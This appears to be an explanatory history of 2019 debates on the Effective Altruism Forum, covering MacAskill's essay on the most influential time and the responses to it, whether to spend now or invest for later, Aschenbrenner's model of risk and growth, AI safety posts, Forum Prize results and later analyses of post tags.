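MacAskill meant his second argument to work whatever prior people chose. Most longtermists he knew would prefer someone in 1600 to have passed resources on to us instead of trying to shape the distant future directly. That person knew nothing of AI or expected utility theory, and could easily have done harm. He believed much the same was true in 1900 and even 1990. He argued that people today are probably missing ideas just as important, so the most influential time is likely in the future.

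He expected moral knowledge to improve too, and noted that population ethics had become a field only in the 1980s. This part of the argument depends on whether there are moral truths to discover. If there are, later people may know them better. If values are only what each person holds, the Victorians had good reason to act on theirs instead of leaving money to descendants who disagreed.

Carl Shulman, a researcher whom MacAskill had credited as an influence on the essay, disputed its claim about how recently anyone could have acted on the risks from AI and engineered plagues. Shulman noted that Alan Turing and other pioneers had discussed the possibility of general AI from the start of the field, and that forward-thinking people had feared engineered plagues in the early 20th century. MacAskill accepted that the claim was "probably just wrong".

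Shulman also argued that the first people to work on a neglected problem achieve much more per person than those who join later. Each person's share of influence shrinks as the population grows, and the longer history goes on, the more likely it is that someone has already settled the future. He thought it quite plausible that an altruist could have done much more in 1960 than today to reduce existential risk directly. If so, influence may already be falling, and now may be a better time for direct work than later. MacAskill agreed that he should have included these factors, but replied that a small population is no advantage if nobody yet knows how to affect the distant future.

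Mogensen found a tension between the first two arguments. If influence has always risen, people today are more influential than everyone before them, which is the kind of special position that MacAskill called improbable in his first argument. Mogensen also denied that the trend favours saving. Direct spending may do more good than it used to, but the good done by investing may have risen just as fast.

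It is also unclear what counts as investing. MacAskill included recruiting impartial altruists, but seemed to treat other lasting changes in a society's values as direct work.

Another commenter drew the opposite lesson from long-run trends. Economic growth has become 1,000 to 10,000 times faster over human history. If it sped up another tenfold, one century could see more growth than all of history so far. The commenter put the chance of a new economic revolution within the next century at well over 10%, and objected to calling the expectation of a quiet century the "outside view".

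### The simulation argument

People in the future might run simulations of their ancestors, and would probably simulate the most important periods most often. MacAskill argued that people who seem to be at the hinge therefore have more reason than others to suspect they are in a simulation. Reducing existential risk would probably matter less there, because a simulated world is unlikely to have a long future. He didn't put much weight on this argument. He thought it more likely that some of the arguments for the hinge hypothesis were weak, and he left simulations out of the chapter.

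Shulman replied with an example in which people at the hinge can influence 10<sup>60</sup> future people, and simulators rerun their lives 10<sup>50</sup> times. If each simulated person affects only their own life, all the copies together affect 10<sup>50</sup> lives, a ten-billionth of the number the originals can influence. Someone choosing how all these indistinguishable people should act would still choose what is best in the real world. The argument works only if most of the value in history is inside simulations.

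### Spending now or investing for later

MacAskill said his essay made no immediate claim about what to do. But it was relevant to how longtermists should divide their resources between reducing existential risk now and "buck-passing" strategies, such as saving money or building a movement. In the chapter he gave the financial case for waiting. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. If its return is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, its share of that economy grows sevenfold in that time.

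The obvious risk is that someone steals the money or that its managers' values change. In the comments, MacAskill argued that a small donor could earn at least 2% a year, and that the annual chance of losing the fund in either way was lower than that. Another user doubted this, citing limited data in which 11% of one group and 18% of another drifted from their values each year. The user also guessed that charities stay true to their founding values for about a decade after their founders leave.

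Small differences in this risk greatly change the fund's expected value. With a 2% annual return, the expected value after a century is about 2.7 times the original sum if the annual chance of losing everything is 1%, but about a third of the original sum if that chance is 3%. MacAskill suggested writing the fund's values down precisely, choosing successors carefully and spreading the money across countries. The other user replied that religious groups with explicit creeds and succession plans had tried similar things, and thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that effective altruists would do so much better.

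Shulman pointed out that effective altruists were already saving most of their resources. Large donors kept most of their money invested, and he estimated that the movement spent perhaps 1–2% of its resources a year, or less. MacAskill agreed, but attributed this mainly to practical constraints rather than a deliberate plan. He favoured a mix of spending now and preparing for later.

Shlegeris argued that the low prior also counts against long-term saving. If money can compound for centuries, the first people able to invest it have far more influence than almost anyone who will ever live, which MacAskill's argument implies is improbable. Shlegeris saw a stronger case for a shorter wait, spent building up a field of AI safety researchers who could do their most useful work in the last years before AI reached human level.

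## Did writing on the long-term future and AI risk grow in 2019?

The number of posts about the long-term future and AI almost certainly rose in 2019, because the total number of posts on the Forum more than doubled. The share of posts about these subjects seems to have grown only slightly, if at all.

### What the main posts argued

In July, MacAskill published a post about what the word "longtermism" should mean. He had proposed the word in October 2017, when people usually said they were "interested in x-risk reduction" (x-risk is short for existential risk). He disliked that phrase partly because many people took "x-risk" to mean only extinction, and partly because the phrase left out other ways to improve the distant future, such as changing people's values or political institutions. He wanted "longtermism" on its own to mean a modest view that much of the public might accept, just as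 environmentalists do not have to believe that the environment is always the most important thing. He kept "strong longtermism" for the more demanding view.

MacAskill's draft definition included the claim that people in the future matter just as much as people alive today. Some readers thought this too strict because it excluded anyone who cared about the indefinite future but gave it a little less weight each year. He meant to exclude that view. Economists often discount future wellbeing by about 1.5% a year simply because it comes later, and at that rate a person living 500 years from now counts for about 1/1,700 as much as a person today. But the informal definition MacAskill settled on in 2021 leaves out the claim about equal weight.

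In a June post, Zabel and Muehlhauser, who worked on catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy, argued that more people worried about such risks should train in information security. They expected states and other attackers to try to steal the work of leading AI projects. A theft could give powerful AI to someone malicious or careless, or intensify a race in which developers released systems before making them safe. Biology has a similar problem, since research on stopping an attack can show attackers where the defences are weak.

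Open Philanthropy had been looking for a security expert since February 2018 without success. Good candidates had many attractive offers paying six or seven figures. Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that there was work for about 3 to 15 such people at the time, mostly on AI. They thought it more likely than not that the number would exceed 25 within ten years, and "plausible" that it would exceed 75. One reader replied that the post had led them to apply for a six-month placement as a security engineer at Google, starting the following Tuesday. In 2023 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours made information security one of its top recommendations, and its article *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* lists the Forum post as further reading.

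On 3 September, the day MacAskill posted his essay on the most influential time in history, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019) presented an economic model that lent support to the Time of Perils view. In the model, new technology makes people richer but also creates dangers. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. Risk therefore rises at first and later falls. Faster growth raises the risk in the short run but gets humanity through the dangerous period sooner, which improves its chances of survival overall. However, if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and safety research soon yields less and less, the model implies that a catastrophe may be impossible to avoid.

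A reader pointed out that the paper's graphs covered hundreds of years, while people worried about AI usually think about the next 20 to 100 years. Over the first century in one graph, faster growth seemed to make extinction more likely. Another reader, who defended much of the model, agreed that if advanced AI arrives in the next 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits of growth may never come.

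Carl Shulman made a more basic criticism, which Shlegeris later quoted in the thread. The model treats humanity as a single decision-maker that weighs consumption against danger, but such a decision-maker would never have built nuclear weapons for war. Countries build them because they fear each other, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024), a later version of the paper, gives two reasons why faster progress usually lowers the total risk. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology, and it makes people willing to give up more consumption for safety. Shulman's criticism still applies to the second reason, which depends on governments acting on what people want.

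In October, Richard Ngo listed 30 questions about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of tasks as well as people can. He thought answering them would probably take expertise from outside AI. For example, he asked which methods for studying animal brains would help researchers understand AI systems, and what the field could learn from safety standards in aerospace engineering. He considered the most vital questions to be those about the problem itself, such as what the strongest arguments are for thinking that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and which of their assumptions are weakest. Gertler liked the list because it might attract scholars who would not otherwise have considered working on AGI safety.

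Shlegeris's AMA in November was about his work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. He spent about half his time on technical research, most of which MIRI kept private, and half on recruitment and outreach. He managed a grant programme that paid for people to study machine learning for three months so that they could move into AI safety. He wrote that the field was growing "in an awkward way". In his view, people disagreed so much about the problem that at least half the experts would think any given researcher's approach was misguided.

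One reader asked Shlegeris about decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, and quoted the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who had said that nobody had written up MIRI's preferred theories as precisely as the standard ones. Shlegeris replied that he found the published criticisms of MIRI's theories unpersuasive. Another user thought that philosophers mostly ask what makes a decision rational, while AI safety researchers ask what decision procedure to build into a machine. On this view, someone can accept causal decision theory, which says the rational act is the one expected to cause the most good, and still not want an AI that always follows it. A third user denied that the two questions were so different.

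Much of the AMA had little to do with AI. Readers asked what the movement could offer people who didn't feel clever or committed enough for jobs like Shlegeris's. One wrote that about 99% of people couldn't get into the nine careers that 80,000 Hours then recommended most highly. An 80,000 Hours employee replied that many of these paths were broader than they looked.

In December, Larks's *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* reviewed a year of research by AI safety organisations to help donors choose between them. He compared his role to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. This was his fourth annual review, so it reflects existing interest among some Forum users.

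### What else readers liked

The most popular post of 2019 was instead an anonymous account, published in February, of spending a year applying for jobs at effective altruist organisations and finding it "really, really hard" to get hired. Its 285 karma was the highest of any post up to mid-April 2020, according to counts a user collected that month.

Eight of the ten posts with the most karma dated from 2019. Only two of the eight were mainly about the long-term future or risks to it: MacAskill's essay on the most influential time, with 174 karma, and the post on information security, with 153. MacAskill's AMA, with 150, covered these subjects among others. The other five were the account of job-hunting and posts about systemic change, the movement's growth, the end of a programme for school students, and how cost-effectiveness estimates can mislead.

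The subject did better by number of comments. Four of the ten posts with the most comments were from 2019, and three of these were about AI or the long-term future: a list of grants by the Long-Term Future Fund (240 comments), Shlegeris's AMA (231) and MacAskill's essay (140). The fourth was the account of job-hunting (182). These counts don't show that AI interested more people than jobs did, because the questions and answers in an AMA are themselves comments, and a few people arguing at length can leave as many comments as a large group.

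### What the prize winners wrote about

The Forum Prize gives a sample from every month of the year. Judges awarded 36 first, second and third prizes for posts published in 2019, counting a series on nuclear war as one entry. Sorted by main subject, they divide as follows:

| Main subject | January–June | July–December | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movement, careers and how to run organisations | 8 | 4 | 12 |
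| The long-term future, AI and catastrophic risks | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Animals and plant-based food | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Poverty, development and climate | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Research methods and general knowledge | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 18 | 36 |

The eight winners on the long-term future, AI and catastrophic risks all came from May or later. Three were mainly about AI: the information security post, Ngo's list, and an argument that recommendation systems for YouTube videos and news feeds raise some of the same problems as more advanced AI. The others were the nuclear war series, Aschenbrenner's paper, a list of institutions that could protect future generations, a list of uncertainties about existential risk, and a study of whether the treaty banning nuclear weapons would lead countries to give them up. Only the information security post won first prize.

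Two of the other winners could arguably join this group, which would raise the total to ten. One argued against early research into cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, partly because such research might uncover dangerous ways to alter the weather. The other had "long-termist" in its title but was about poverty. Gertler summarised it as advising long-termists who care about poverty to consider tackling its root causes.

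The few animal posts cover a wide range of topics. One, on small animals' brain size relative to their body size, said that a person has as many neurons as a half-full bucket of ants. Another examined whether companies would keep the welfare promises that campaigners had won, and found that the promises might achieve less than hoped. The April winners included an interview with a scientist about consciousness in invertebrates and a report on farmed fish.

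The number of longtermist winners rose from three in the first half of the year to five in the second, but this increase is too small to show a trend, especially as only a handful of judges chose the winners. Several users were surprised that the account of job-hunting won nothing in February. One judge explained that he had found it very helpful but valued the winning research more. Gertler added that votes depend heavily on how many people see a post, so a post shared in large Facebook groups will get more votes than an equally good post that isn't.

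In the comments on the June announcement, one user called the information security post a "relatively bad first place". The user thought it read more like an announcement from Open Philanthropy than a contribution to knowledge, and that it would have attracted little attention if someone else had written it. A judge who had voted for the post replied that he liked career advice about openings few people had considered, and that the link with Open Philanthropy had played at most a small part in his vote. The critic partly withdrew the objection.

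In December 2019 Larks, one of the judges, withdrew his AI review from consideration, which probably lowered the longtermist count. The previous year's edition had won first prize in December 2018. According to the comments on the December 2019 announcement, he found the decision difficult but thought a win would look like a conflict of interest. A prize for the review would have displaced the third-placed post, on risks in policy work, and raised the longtermist total to nine.

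### What later studies of tags found

Two Forum users later tried to measure the mix of subjects across all posts. Both used tags, the labels that mark what a post is about.

One analyst downloaded every post and grouped the tags under the headings on the Forum's own list, so a post could count under several headings. Posts about the movement itself, and about subjects such as rationality, far outnumbered those on any single cause. AI, animal welfare and catastrophic risks each had roughly the same number of posts, and global development had about half as many. The proportions changed surprisingly little over the years. Animal welfare's share peaked in 2018–19 and then fell somewhat, while AI's seemed to be rising, but the analyst thought these changes could be noise.

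The other user analysed the 106 months from September 2014 to June 2023, using the 50 most common of about 950 tags. 92% of posts had at least one of these 50 tags. For each of the ten most common, the user plotted the percentage of each month's posts that carried the tag, smoothed over six months. No subject had come to dominate the forum by 2019. The clearest change, a rise in posts tagged "AI safety", began around autumn 2021.

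This second study also found that the median post tagged "longtermism" was older than the median post tagged "global health and development". That counts against the common story that effective altruism began with causes like distributing bed nets and later abandoned them for work on the long-term future. The author concluded that the Forum had added longtermist subjects to its older ones without replacing them.

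Tags are a weak guide to 2019 in particular. The Forum introduced them only after that year, so people had to label 2019 posts in retrospect, and many early posts have no tags. The average number of tags per post also rose, from 1.6 in September 2014 to 3.9 in June 2023. If a subject's share of all tags had stayed the same, the percentage of posts carrying its tag would still have grown 2.4-fold. A slow rise in one subject's share of posts may therefore come from people adding more tags to each post.

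The categories can also hide longtermist writing. A reader of the first study noticed that it counted nuclear war under catastrophic risks rather than long-term risks. Combining the two groups would make existential risk look like a much larger subject, though perhaps not a faster-growing one. The second study had a similar problem because "AI risk" and "AI safety" were separate tags. Use of "AI risk" peaked in mid-2022, and "AI safety" then replaced it.

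Both studies also leave out what people wrote elsewhere. Many AI safety researchers posted on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work, where Larks's review also appeared. So AI could have become much more important to effective altruists in 2019 without taking up more of the Forum. The same problem applies to global development, because organisations often publish their reports only on their own websites.

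A commenter on the second study suggested looking instead at the EA Survey, which covers people's top causes and where they donate. The commenter thought that the movement's most involved members had always cared about both poverty and extinction risk, and that the Forum mostly reflected them. They thought writing for the general public had changed more, from poverty and animals towards AI and engineered diseases, so newer and less involved members had probably changed more too. The commenter then found a chart in the 2020 survey that seemed to show a real shift in priorities, but was not happy with how it grouped the causes. Steady proportions on the Forum therefore don't rule out a change in the wider movement.

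By the middle of 2023, AI safety had a larger share of posts than any other subject had ever had on the Forum. The second study's author suggested that this probably had a lot to do with events such as the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The rise began in autumn 2021, nearly two years after the end of 2019. ChatGPT came out about a year later, in November 2022, so these events can explain only the later part of the rise.
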